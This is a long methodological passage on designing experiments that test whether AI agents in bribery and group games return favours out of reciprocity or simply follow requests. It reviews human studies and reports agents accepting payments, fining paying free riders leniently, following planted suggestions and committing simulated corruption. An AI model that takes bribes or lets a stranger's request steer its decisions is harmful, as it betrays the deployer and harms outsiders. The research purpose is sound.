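The evidence for the 2.88 dollars is modest. Cox had 32 pairs in each of these two games, and the difference was significant when comparing averages (*p* = 0.018) but not quite in a rank-based test (*p* = 0.061). Two later studies with online participants did not replicate it. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, replicated first movers' trust but not second movers' reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, got the same result with people in the United States. Neither null result proves that people do not reciprocate, but an agent that shows no reciprocity in this design may not differ much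 from people.

The design is easy to adapt to the bribery game. In one arm, the briber transfers 6 and the official accepts it, so X will leave the briber with 28 and the official with 54, while Y will leave both with 48. In the control arm, nobody transfers anything, and the prompt offers the official a choice between X and Y with the same final payoffs for it and the other player. If the official chooses Y equally often in both arms, it is responding to the payoffs and not to the briber's generosity. The designer can build a control for any other transfer by entering its value in the payoff formulas.

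Cox's game without returns can also test the briber. If a briber agent still pays when the official has no favour to grant, it cannot be paying for a favour. It may be generous, or it may not have understood the rules.

### Chosen gifts and rolls of the dice

Removing the gift changes the story as well as the motive, since the official no longer receives anything. Another method keeps the gift but takes the decision away from the giver. *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) used this method with 112 students in Zurich.

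Both players started with 12 points. Player A could give B up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from B. Player B could then reward A by handing over points, or spend points to reduce A's income by three times as much. Each B stated a response to every possible move by A before learning which one had occurred. In one treatment A chose the move, and in the other an experimenter determined it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of B. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, so that B had no reason to consider the random process unusually favorable or unfavorable.

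B returned an average of 6.55 points when A chose to give the full 6, but only 1.39 when the dice produced the same gift. The median return was 9 points when A chose and 0 when the dice did. B also reduced A's income by an average of 8.09 points when A chose to take 6, compared with 1.43 when the dice made that choice. When A had a choice, 76% of the Bs rewarded or punished in a recognisably reciprocal way, compared with 39% when A had none.

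The effect is much clearer than the one Cox found. Falk and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier experiments had produced little evidence that intentions matter for rewards. The first mover in those games could be more or less kind but could not do harm, so a gift may not have stood out as a friendly act. Rewarding the first mover also often increased the players' total income, so people may have done it for that reason. In Falk and colleagues' game, a reward only moved points from one player to the other.

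Both problems affect the bribery game. The briber can choose to offer nothing but cannot take anything from the official, so a transfer may seem too ordinary and a study could miss real reciprocity. Agents playing the official may also choose Y because it adds 14 talers to the pair's joint income. The random-draw arm removes the second problem because Y adds the same 14 talers whether the briber or the software picks the transfer. A designer can reduce the first by letting the briber take points from the official as well as give them, though this moves the game further from the original.

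For agents, the software would draw the transfer at random, with each amount as likely as it was when briber agents chose for themselves. It would deduct the transfer from the briber and tell the official that the briber had no choice. Everything else in the prompt should stay the same. If the official grants the favour equally often after chosen and drawn transfers but less often in Cox's control, it is reacting to receiving money rather than to generosity. The results of Falk and colleagues are public, so a model might also imitate them, as it might the results from Bonn.

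### Gifts without a request

A bribe normally comes with an expectation, even if the briber never mentions it. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) tested whether a gift can influence a decision when nobody asks for anything. According to the American Economic Association's summary, 740 undergraduates in Munich chose products for a client, played by another student.

*Delegation and Rewards* (Vetter, 2012) describes the design. The decision-maker bought one of two producers' products for the client, and one producer, chosen at random, could give the decision-maker a small gift. Decision-makers were significantly more likely to choose the giver's product, even when the other product had the higher expected payoff for the client. Most of them fully understood that the producer had given the gift only to influence them.

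This is good evidence that people return favours at a third party's expense without being asked. It does not show that they see the gift as kind. The decision-makers knew what the producer wanted, so they may have felt obliged to satisfy a wish they had inferred. An agent playing the official might infer a request from a transfer in the same way.

In their 2012 working paper, Malmendier and Schmidt also report a strong negative response when a producer withheld the gift. An official may likewise resent a briber who could have paid but sent 0, in which case the difference between the official's responses to transfers of 6 and 0 would reflect both gratitude and resentment. Adding an arm where the rules do not let the briber pay would separate the two.

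Vetter reversed the order of events. One player, the decision-maker, earned a fixed 100 points and had to divide points between two others, but could let one of them, who represented a lobby, choose the division instead. Afterwards, whichever of the two had done better could send the decision-maker up to 25 points, which the experimenters tripled. The lobby could not commit in advance to paying. Decision-makers still favoured it at the other player's expense, and it often rewarded them. The decision-maker and the lobby earned more than they would have without the option of a reward, but total welfare fell.

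The decision-makers in Vetter's experiment chose whether to grant favours before they had received anything, so their favours could not be repayments. A bribery study can use the same order in a single round, where the official chooses X or Y and the briber then decides whether to pay. If the official grants the favour more often when the rules allow a later payment, it is probably doing so because it expects one.

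In *Corrupt Reciprocity*, Lambsdorff and Frank used a game closer to ordinary bribery to compare a gift with an open request. Students playing businesspeople each transferred 20 euros to a student playing a public servant, who could report the payment, keep it and do nothing, or give up 10 euros to award the businessperson a contract. Awarding the contract also cost the charity Médecins Sans Frontières an 8-euro donation. Some public servants received a form with the payment labeled a gift and no request, while others received one with the payment labeled a bribe and a request for the contract in return.

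The public servants awarded the contract in 13% of cases with the gift form and 16% with the bribe form. This small difference does not rule out an effect of requests, because the 95% interval runs from about 8 percentage points fewer contracts with the bribe form to 13 points more. The forms also differed in both the label and the request. If the word "bribe" put people off while the request encouraged them, the two effects could have cancelled out. Lambsdorff and Frank also presented the rules without drawing attention to the wording, so some participants may have overlooked it.

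Public servants may also have awarded contracts out of fear, because a cheated businessperson could report the deal and leave both with nothing. Businesspeople did this in 21 of 83 cases. At that rate, a public servant who kept the money without awarding the contract would earn about 15 euros on average, compared with 10 for awarding it. Awarding the contract therefore lowered their average earnings, although they may have expected more retaliation than there was. An agent study can avoid this uncertainty by giving the briber no way to retaliate.

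### Crossing the payment with a request

The simplest way to correct the problem in Lambsdorff and Frank's design is to vary the payment and the request separately. Here is how it would work in a single round, with the official's goal left out of the prompt. The briber is a script that sends either 0 or 6 talers, and its note contains either a plain greeting or a request to choose Y. The greeting ensures that the official always has a note to read. These rates of granting the favour are invented:

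| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 5% | 35% |
| Payment | 20% | 80% |

The effect of a request without a payment is 35 − 5 = 30 percentage points. The official gains nothing by agreeing and has no generosity to repay, so the effect supports instruction-following. The note might also have drawn attention to option Y without the official reading it as a request. Another arm can test this with a note that mentions Y without asking for it, such as "I see that you can choose X or Y."

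A payment without a request has an effect of 20 − 5 = 15 points. This is consistent with reciprocity, a preference for equal payoffs, or an official that treats the transfer as an unspoken request. Cox's control and the random draw can narrow down these explanations. An expectation of further payments is not a good explanation because the game has only one round.

If the two effects simply added up, the official would grant the favour in 5 + 30 + 15 = 50% of games with both a payment and a request. The actual figure in this example is 80%, so the interaction is

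80 − 35 − 20 + 5 = 30 points.

The request adds 30 points without a payment and 60 with one. This supports the idea that the payment and the request strengthen each other's effect, but it does not favour either reciprocity or obedience as the explanation. A grateful official may need the request to learn how to repay the briber, while an obedient one may take a request more seriously when it comes with money.

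The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds of a favour are the number of games with one divided by the number without. In this example, a request multiplies the odds by about 10 without a payment and 16 with one. With 100 games in each cell, the difference between 10 and 16 could easily be due to chance, whereas the 30-point interaction has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. The number of extra favours is the right measure for estimating harm, but a claim that a payment changes how the official treats requests should hold on both scales.

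When the payment and the request come from the same player, the experiment cannot show whether the official is returning generosity or following the request. A version with two bribers could separate these explanations. One briber pays and sends only a greeting, the other pays nothing and asks for the favour, and the official can grant the favour to only one of them. An official that mainly returns generosity should choose the one that paid, while one that mainly follows requests should choose the one that asked. The experimenter would need to vary which briber appears first and allow the official to refuse both.

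### The last round and the goal in the prompt

A single-round game excludes later payments, but many real exchanges take place within an ongoing relationship. To measure how much the prospect of further payments affects the official's choice, the designer can have a scripted briber pay 6 in each of ten rounds and save the record just before the official chooses in round 10. One copy of the prompt then describes this as round 10 of 30, and another as round 10 of 10. The two prompts are otherwise identical.

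In the last round, granting the favour (Y) costs the official 6 talers and cannot earn it anything later. When more rounds remain, refusing saves those 6 talers but may lose the official the next transfer, which is worth 18. An official that acts only for future income should therefore grant the favour when more rounds remain and refuse it in the last round. The share of favours that disappears in the last round estimates what the future was worth to the official. The share that remains needs another explanation, such as habit, since the official may simply continue the pattern of the nine earlier rounds in its record. A single-round arm with the same transfer can check for habit.

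The effect of a goal is easiest to see in this last round. If the official is prompted to maximise its own earnings and still chooses Y, it has not followed that instruction correctly. It may have miscalculated, obeyed the briber or reciprocated the transfer. If it chooses X with this instruction but Y without it, the instruction has overridden some other tendency, which the payment and request arms can then identify.

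A separate set of prompts concerns returning favours directly:

| Line added to the official's prompt | What the arm measures |
|---|---|
| None | how the official behaves without guidance |
| "Return favours when other players treat you well." | whether it recognises Y as a way to return one |
| "Do not let payments influence your decision." | whether an instruction can remove the effect of a payment |

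All three arms need a version with the payment and one without. If the official grants more favours after a payment despite the prohibition, obedience to the prompt cannot explain the increase. If the increase disappears under the prohibition, this does not show that the official was only following instructions in the other arms, because a person who normally repays gifts may also stop when an employer forbids it. The arm with no added line is therefore the main evidence about the model's own tendency, and the prohibition arm shows how easily a deployer can control it.

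Telling an official not to be influenced by payments is also different from telling it not to grant requests. An official could ignore the money and still choose Y because the briber asked for it. A company that wants its agent to resist both payments and requests should test both instructions.

### What might explain the lenient fines

These tests help interpret Baltaji and Varshney's main result. Their GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders who offered a payment an average of 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 for those who did not. The experimenters did not assign offers at random, so the free riders who offered payments may have had more lenient leaders.

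An invented example shows how strong this sorting would have to be to explain the whole gap. Half of the leaders fine every free rider 8 points and the other half fine every free rider 1 point, whether or not anyone pays. The two halves contain equally many free riders, but 90% of those under lenient leaders make an offer and only 10% of those under strict ones do. The average fine is then

with an offer: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7

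without an offer: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3.

No leader in this example responds to payments, yet the averages are close to the real ones. Such extreme sorting is unlikely, but the real comparison also combines games with different budgets for fines and different returns on contributions. These differences give leaders more reasons to differ. A better analysis would compare free riders who faced the same leader in the same round, some with an offer and some without.

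The games with a scripted free rider partly solve this problem, because the scripted player offered 1 point whether the leader was strict or lenient. In these games, leaders with only their own earnings to consider fined free riders an average of 1.2 points after a 1-point offer and 6.5 after no offer. Leaders instructed to put the group first fined them 0.2 and 1.3 points. The scripted player made 1,800 offers under each set of instructions, while ordinary members made at most about 270. If the averages include the scripted player's offers, they mostly reflect how leaders treated that player, and the sorting of ordinary payers cannot explain the low fines.

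Another explanation is that leaders go easy on the payer because fines don't change its behavior. The scripted player never contributes, however heavily the leader fines it, so a leader may stop fining it. This is especially likely if the leader is trying to protect the group's earnings, since fines destroy points. Separating this explanation from reciprocity would require a condition the experiment lacks, in which a scripted free rider pays the leader nothing.

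The instruction to maximise earnings could also have produced leniency, but leniency may not have been profitable. When leaders with only their own earnings to consider declined an offer, the member's next contribution rose by 2.9 points on average, which was worth between 0.9 and 2.0 points to the leader, depending on the rate of return. The smallest possible payment was 1 point. The comparison is rough because members whose offers leaders rejected may have differed from the rest. Still, a leader that calculated well would have had reason to accept the payment and fine the free rider anyway whenever the fine was likely to raise contributions.

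Leniency persisted when leaders had instructions to put the group first, which might seem to rule out the pursuit of earnings. It does not, because every leader's prompt still ended with the goal of maximising its own total. How well leniency persisted also depends on the measure:

| Leader's instructions | Points by which the average fine was lower with an offer | Percentage reduction |
|---|---|---|
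| Own earnings only | 5.9 | 77% |
| Own and group earnings | 1.7 | 81% |
| Group earnings first | 1.6 | 70% |

The percentage reduction hardly changed, but the points an offer saved fell by almost three-quarters. The instruction about the group may have removed much of the advantage of paying, or it may only have lowered all fines by about the same proportion. A version without the personal goal would show whether the leader still shows any leniency when it is not told to seek money for itself.

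The goal alone does not seem to make every model lenient either, since Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders had the same goal and did not generally go easier on the few members who offered a payment.

A leader could also have been obeying a request, since members could attach a note to each payment and may often have done so. Baltaji and Varshney grouped the fines by whether a member made an offer, not by whether the leader accepted it. A leader that rejected the payment and then spared the member would therefore count as lenient, although it had received nothing. Comparing accepted offers with rejected ones, and offers that included a note with offers that didn't, would give some indication of whether leaders reacted to the money or the words, but a proper test would assign payments and notes at random.

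A deployer should take the leniency seriously whatever its cause, but calling it reciprocity or corruption requires evidence that this design does not provide.

### How far a suggestion can move a choice

Models sometimes follow suggestions that come with no payment, so a briber's request may influence them even without the bribe. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) measured how a pre-filled answer affects seven models in two single-round games.

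In the extraction game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 units from a shared resource, which loses value if the group takes too much. In the contribution game, each player gives between 0 and 30 points, and the group receives a benefit only if the total reaches 60. The prompt either contained no suggestion or stated a number as the player's extraction or contribution for the round, followed by one of four sentences that each left the model free to choose another number.

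Montero-Porras and colleagues had access to the probability that each model assigned to each answer, so they did not have to estimate it from repeated runs. They define the pull of a default as

pull = (probability of the number when it is pre-filled) − (probability of the same number without a default).

A pull of 0.5 means that the default added 50 percentage points to the chance that the model would choose that number. The averages were:

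| Wording of the default | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and the model can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, and the model should select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system, and the model should choose its preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Emphasising the model's own preference reduced the default's influence in both games. Presenting the default as a suggestion from the system increased its influence in the extraction game but not in the contribution game. Some models reacted strongly to these small changes in wording. When the default was to extract 18 units, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with a probability of at least 0.99 under three of the wordings and 0.00 under the one that emphasised its preference. GPT-5.1 followed a default of 26 units with a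 probability of at least 0.92 under every wording, even though 26 served no strategic purpose.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but the averages do not clearly support this. The largest difference between wordings in the extraction game was 0.29, while results for a single wording had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across models and default values. Wording and model both clearly matter. The researchers also found that defaults had a stronger pull when they conflicted with the model's usual first choice, but part of this follows from how pull is defined. If a model already chooses a number 90% of the time, a default can add at most 10 percentage points.

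No other player had done anything generous in these games, so reciprocity cannot explain the shifts. A note that names option Y might sway an official in a similar way, perhaps more than the money does. However, the defaults came from the game's instructions, and a model may trust another player's suggestions less. The GPT models also answered without reasoning first, whereas agents in practice often reason before they act.

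The crossed design could also include the sentence about preferences, with half of the notes that request Y ending "but choose whichever option you prefer." This weakens the instruction without changing the payment or its generosity. If favours after a payment fall sharply when the note includes this sentence, the official was probably responding to the request more than to the money. A small drop would fit reciprocity better, though it could also come from a model that ignores such sentences.

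### Whether the distinction holds for a trained system

Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open why the defaults worked. The cause might be instruction-following, a tendency to stay near any number in view, or a pattern in the training text, and they deliberately avoid describing the shifts as preferences or intentions. Their caution raises a broader doubt about whether reciprocity and instruction-following are distinct in a language model.

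One view is that reciprocity and instruction-following are not distinct in a language model. A model learns from human writing that people repay gifts, and further training rewards it for working out what others want and providing it. When a briber sends 6 talers without a word, the model may infer that the briber wants Y and comply, just as it would with a written request. On this view, the payment is just another form of instruction, and "returning generosity" is a more human description of the same trained helpfulness. The "because" in the definition of reciprocity would then refer to a motive the model may not have.

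The opposing view is that an experiment can distinguish reciprocity from instruction-following by measuring what changes the agent's choice, without settling whether a model has motives. Cox inferred reciprocity from the difference between two games with the same payoffs, without observing his participants' motives. Parents and neighbours also teach people to return favours, but this does not make every returned favour an act of obedience. If an official agent grants more favours after a transfer the briber chose than after a random one, with no request and no later rounds, its behaviour depends on the briber's choice. A simple rule of doing what the text asks does not predict that difference.

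The second view is more useful for designing experiments, but the first reveals a gap in existing ones. Only a transfer the giver chose can imply a request, so comparing chosen and random transfers, as Falk and colleagues do, does not separate gratitude from compliance with an inferred wish. Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment has the same ambiguity, since most of the decision-makers knew why they had received a gift.

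A variation on Cox's game without returns can help distinguish reciprocity from instruction-following. Briber agents first play a version in which the official has no choice to make and so cannot help them. Some will send money anyway. The experimenter then gives the official a choice between X and Y, and truthfully explains that the briber did not know about it when sending the money. The transfer was generous but could not have been a request for Y. Other officials receive the same amounts from a random draw and face the same choice. If officials choose Y more often after a gift than after a random draw, the difference is much harder to attribute to an inferred instruction.

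Even that result would not show that the agent feels gratitude. A model could produce the same result by applying a learned rule, "help those who chose to help you", without any feeling. But following this rule differs from obedience in its consequences. An official that follows it will resist a stranger who merely asks for a favour, yet may still favour a supplier that once gave it something without expecting a favour in return. If an official mainly follows requests instead, anyone who can send it a message may be able to exploit it without giving it anything.

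## Running the study and judging what it shows

A bribery study that crossed two wordings with four treatments of the notes, four history lengths, three descriptions of the counterpart and the four combinations of payment and request would have 384 arms for a single model. Few questions need that many arms, even when the budget allows them. A handful can answer one question well if the researchers choose the question before they see the results and don't overestimate how much independent evidence they have.

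### The order of the work

A complete study has six steps:

1. Check comprehension with payoff questions in a separate conversation. If the model fails, the researchers have to explain the game more clearly or leave that model out, and they should decide which before they see how it plays.
2. Run a pilot with about 20 pairs per arm on every model. This shows how often the models refuse, how much pairs differ and whether the software reads the replies correctly. The pilot can also include the changed-payoff games that test for recitation. Its games stay out of the final results, because the researchers may change the prompts after seeing them.
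3. Fix the analysis plan and publish it with a date. The plan names the main outcome, the main comparison, the number of pairs and the treatment of missing moves. Without a plan, it is easy to find something by accident. Twenty independent comparisons with no real effect behind them have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.
4. Run the main arms in random order over the same days. A company can change a hosted model without notice, and if one arm ran before the change and another after it, the change would look like an effect of the experiment.
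5. Repeat the main comparison with other wordings and other models.
6. Read a random sample of transcripts from every arm, without knowing which arm each came from. The sample should include games in which nothing seemed to happen, because reading only the games with recorded bribes can't reveal bribes that the software missed.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that nearly all of them left out comprehension questions and worked examples. They suggest that the tasks were simple enough not to need them. The bribery game is harder because it involves a fee and a tripled transfer.

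Wang and colleagues also tested how the technical set-up affects four models. When Qwen2.5-7B had to make 25 risky choices in one reply instead of one at a time, its consistency score fell from 0.98 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect consistency. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. In a second set of games, offering the answers as multiple-choice options changed the models' decisions in 11 of 20 comparisons. A briber agent should therefore play one round at a time and write its transfer as a number.

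Wang and colleagues recommend using the provider's default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. They also advise fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random process, so that others can repeat the run. In a study with many games, each game needs its own recorded seed, because a shared seed could produce the same game repeatedly.

Their review also found that researchers commonly discard invalid answers and keep going until they have enough valid ones. Only four of the 12 studies reported how many they discarded. In a bribery study, this practice would replace every refusal with a game that the model played. Researchers should report how many games they started, so readers can calculate the bounds for missing moves.

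### What to keep when money is short

If the study has to be smaller, the long game is the easiest part to give up. With two arms of 33 pairs each, 30 rounds and up to three decisions per round, it can take 2 × 33 × 30 × 3 = 5,940 decisions. A single-round game with a scripted briber needs only one reply from the official.

A small study can use single-round games and keep the four payment-by-request arms. It should add a fifth arm with a payment and no request, in which the favour does not harm outsiders. With five wordings, 20 games per wording in each arm and two models, this design takes 5 × 5 × 20 × 2 = 1,000 replies. Each model plays 100 games per arm, which is usually enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points if the difference is similar across wordings.

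If even this is too expensive, researchers can cut the harmless arm first, but then they can't make any claim about whether the agent cared about the victims. They can cut the two arms with a request next. They have to keep the arm with neither a payment nor a request, because without it they can't tell whether the payment made any difference. Dropping the second model is less damaging, because it only limits the conclusion to one model.

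Single-round games can't show a corrupt relationship forming or breaking down near the end, and their results aren't comparable with the Bonn averages. But a clear answer about one decision is more useful than results from 30 rounds that could have several explanations. A later study can add penalties, identity labels, free notes and disclosure.

### Why the pair is the unit of observation

When a study uses long games, a pair's rounds mostly repeat the same information, because an official who has just granted a favour and received another transfer is likely to grant the next one too. Each Bonn treatment had 18 pairs and 30 rounds, which makes 540 choices of X or Y, but these provide less evidence than 540 independent choices would.

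Abbink and colleagues counted pairs, and their figures show how much this matters. With outsider harm and no risk of disqualification, officials granted the favour in 65% of rounds. If every round had been an independent draw with that probability, the standard deviation of the favour rate across pairs would have been

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 30) ≈ 0.09.

The actual standard deviation across pairs was 0.29, with individual officials granting the favour in 13% to 97% of rounds. For estimating the average, one pair's 30 rounds therefore gave about as much information as 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.29² ≈ 2.7 independent rounds. Treating all the rounds as independent when comparing this treatment with the one that added the risk of disqualification would give a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.11. Small chance differences between the treatments would then appear statistically significant.

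In a group game, each group counts as one independent observation. The 396 students in *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* played in 99 fixed groups, so a comparison of its experimental conditions rests on 99 observations. In Baltaji and Varshney's study, the scripted free rider made 1,800 offers under each set of leader instructions, but these came from only 120 groups. If groups shared a record, the whole session would count as one observation.

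The simplest correct analysis is to calculate one favour rate for each pair and compare those rates between arms. Researchers should publish these rates as well as the averages. Abbink and colleagues printed the favour rate and average transfer of every pair, so others can use the data to plan new studies.

### How many pairs to run

Suppose a designer wants to detect a fall in the favour rate from 0.65 to 0.43, the difference that the risk of disqualification made in Bonn. The number of pairs per arm is approximately

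*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *d*²

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations across pairs in the two arms and *d* is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% in a two-sided test. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80%. With the Bonn standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.34,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.084 + 0.116) / 0.048 ≈ 32.4,

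so the study needs 33 pairs per arm. Abbink and colleagues had 18, which gives a power of only about 55%. They used one-sided tests, which look for a change in one direction only and would need 26 pairs for 80% power.

They did find a significant fall, but a small study that reaches significance tends to overestimate the effect, because smaller estimates would have missed the threshold. A new study should therefore plan for a smaller difference. Halving the difference multiplies the number of pairs by four:

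| Fall in the favour rate to detect | Pairs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 33 |
| 0.15 | 70 |
| 0.11 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 627 |

These numbers hold only if pairs of agents differ as much as pairs of people do, and there is no reason to expect that. Wang and colleagues measured how much separate runs of a model varied in five economic decisions, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average standard deviation was 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.23 for people. Detecting the fall of 0.22 would take 4 pairs by the formula if the favour rate had a standard deviation of 0.10 in both arms, and 52 pairs if the standard deviation were 0.40.

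The measurements by Wang and colleagues can't replace a pilot because they come from single decisions, not from two agents reacting to each other over 30 rounds. Small early differences could push some pairs toward constant bribery and others toward none, which would make bribery rates vary more between pairs of agents than between pairs of people.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With 20 pairs and roughly bell-shaped data, the true value could be almost 1.5 times the estimate, and the study would then need more than twice as many pairs as planned. It's safer to plan for a value near that upper limit. If all 20 pairs behave identically, the estimate is zero, but up to about 14% of all pairs could still behave differently without any appearing in the pilot.

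### Why a thousand runs of one prompt are not a thousand models

Repeating a prompt on the same model makes the estimate for that prompt and model more precise. It gives no information about other prompts or models, just as asking one student the same question a thousand times wouldn't show what students in general think.

Even harmless changes to the wording of a prompt can make a large difference to the results. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 almost always split the money equally. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied widely between versions, and it gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

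They also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts before the user's text. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but a longer one written for DeepSeek's product made several models more generous. A company that wants to know how its purchasing agent will behave should therefore run the game with the system prompt the agent will have.

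Spreading a fixed number of games over several wordings usually gives a better estimate. Imagine that the favour rate has a standard deviation of 0.15 across equally reasonable wordings and 0.30 across pairs that read the same wording. For the average rate over all such wordings, the standard errors are

100 pairs, one wording: √(0.15² + 0.30²/100) ≈ 0.15

100 pairs, ten wordings: √(0.15²/10 + 0.30²/100) ≈ 0.06.

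Even ten thousand pairs would leave the error at 0.15 if they all used one wording. Both arms of a comparison should use the same set of wordings, so that the effect of a wording that raises favours in both arms cancels out.

Models are harder to average over, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the models that companies will deploy. Two or three models can show that a result isn't limited to one model, but they can't support a claim about language models in general. In Baltaji and Varshney's study, for instance, an average of the GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 groups would describe neither group. Researchers should report each model separately, with its exact version and the dates of the runs.

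### Whether people behave the same way outside the laboratory

A well-run experiment can still be a poor guide to behaviour at work. In *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, Armantier and Boly (2008) tested this for people with an unusually close comparison. They had people mark the same 20 dictation papers, in the same order, in two settings. In Montreal, 125 participants knew they were in an experiment. In Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, a recruiting firm found 166 people for what looked like an ordinary part-time job, and they learned about the experiment only afterwards.

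The eleventh paper came with an offer of money and a request to find few mistakes. It contained 20 mistakes, and any paper with more than 15 failed, so an accurate grader would have failed it. Some graders received the basic wage and bribe. Others received a 40% higher wage, a bribe twice as large, or a warning that the employer would check some of their marking and deduct money for errors.

With the basic wage and bribe, 67% of graders in Montreal and slightly under half in Ouagadougou accepted the bribe. Differences in age, religiousness and other personal characteristics explained much of this gap. Higher wages made graders less likely to accept, and this effect did not differ significantly between the two cities. Checking the marking had no significant effect on acceptance in either city. The larger bribe raised acceptance only in Ouagadougou, where it also made those who accepted more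 likely to pass the paper.

The agreement on wages is encouraging, but the test was weak because each condition had only 30 to 45 graders in each city. In a simple comparison of percentages, the two wage effects could have differed by about 30 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant. Armantier and Boly also point out that their graders were not professionals, that each was offered only one bribe, and that the experiment covered only the official's side of the exchange.

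Armantier and Boly (2013), in *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field in Burkina Faso*, later added a laboratory in a developing country to the comparison and again found that several effects were statistically indistinguishable across the settings. Armantier and Boly (2012), in *On the External Validity of Laboratory Experiments on Corruption*, reviewed other corruption experiments and found broadly similar effects whether the design was abstract or realistic, but they did not consider the question settled.

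*Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues, 2021) compared individuals instead of effects. The leaders of 206 communities in Mozambique played a bribery game with ten of their own citizens. Citizens could send the leader part of their money, and the leader then picked one citizen to receive a bonus. The leader also received whatever the chosen citizen had kept, so a selfish leader would pick the citizen who had sent the least, but 39% of leaders picked someone else.

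Armand and colleagues had also given each leader 400 meticais, about 6 dollars, to buy refreshments for community meetings, and recorded how much the leader spent. Leaders who kept more of this money tended to reward larger bribes in the game, and citizens sent them more. This is good evidence that the game captured something about these leaders, although the refreshment money was itself a small test the researchers set up. What citizens said about paying bribes did not predict how much they sent.

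None of this automatically carries over to language models. A village leader has the same habits and relationships when playing the game as when handling the refreshment money. But an agent at work may have a different system prompt, different tools and a much longer task than it had in the game, and any of these could change its behaviour.

Armantier and Boly's design would be a good way to test agents. The agent checks 20 invoices, each with a known number of errors, and the eleventh comes with an offer to pay money into an account that the agent controls. The researchers run the whole system, so no real supplier or customer loses anything. They can measure the favour by how many more errors the agent overlooks on that invoice than it usually does. If doubling the payment increases favours both in this task and in the abstract game, the game is a useful guide to that effect. It would still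 be risky to predict the share of agents that take bribes at work from the share that take them in the game, since even among people acceptance rates differed between settings.

### When the rules of the institution change

Agents at work also operate under an organisation's rules. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* tests how much these rules matter by having agents play government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. A program called the Game Master passes messages between them and determines the results of their actions. The simulation has three sets of rules, labelled "communist", "socialist" and "US federal", none of which is a model of a real country. The communist version concentrates executive power, the socialist one has an elected parliament and a formal role for labour organisations, and the federal one separates the branches of government.

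Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 28,112 segments of the transcripts and scored each for 14 kinds of misconduct. A run counts as having core corruption if at least one segment passes the threshold for bribery, extortion, embezzlement or one of five similar categories. The rates were:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% |
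| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Every Qwen3.5-4B run counted as corrupt (saturation), so the rules made no measurable difference. The researchers conclude that, for models below saturation, the rules mattered more than the choice of model.

Their figures support this for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The average rate for these two models varies by 36 percentage points between sets of rules, while the models' averages differ by 26. But when the three other Qwen models are included, average rates differ by 21 points between sets of rules and by 70 between models. It is safer to conclude that the rules and the model both matter and that they interact, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worst under the federal rules and GPT-5-mini under the communist ones.

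Each combination had only 8 to 12 runs, so even these differences are uncertain. Claude's rate was zero, with a 95% interval reaching 31%, and GPT-5-mini's was 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%. The sets of rules also differ in the number of agents, the economy and the political labels, so we can't tell which rule helped. GPT-5-mini showed a broadly similar pattern of failures when the researchers removed the labels. They say they have not yet done the runs that would isolate the effects of private messages, transfers and a charter against bribery.

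The AI judge's errors are another problem. The researchers had at least three people rate each of 200 randomly chosen segments and compared the majority view with the judge's. The human raters agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that the raters considered corrupt. Because the judge missed more corrupt segments than it wrongly flagged, the researchers describe the reported rates as mildly conservative.

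That reasoning works for segments but not necessarily for whole runs, because a single false alarm makes an honest run count as corrupt. If all 28,112 segments came from the 180 runs in the main results, the runs averaged about 156 segments each. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest segments and its errors were independent, 79% of completely honest runs would contain at least one false alarm. The real rate can't have been that high everywhere, since none of Claude's ten socialist runs counted as having core corruption. But it could vary with a model's writing style, and the judge has more chances to make a mistake in longer transcripts.

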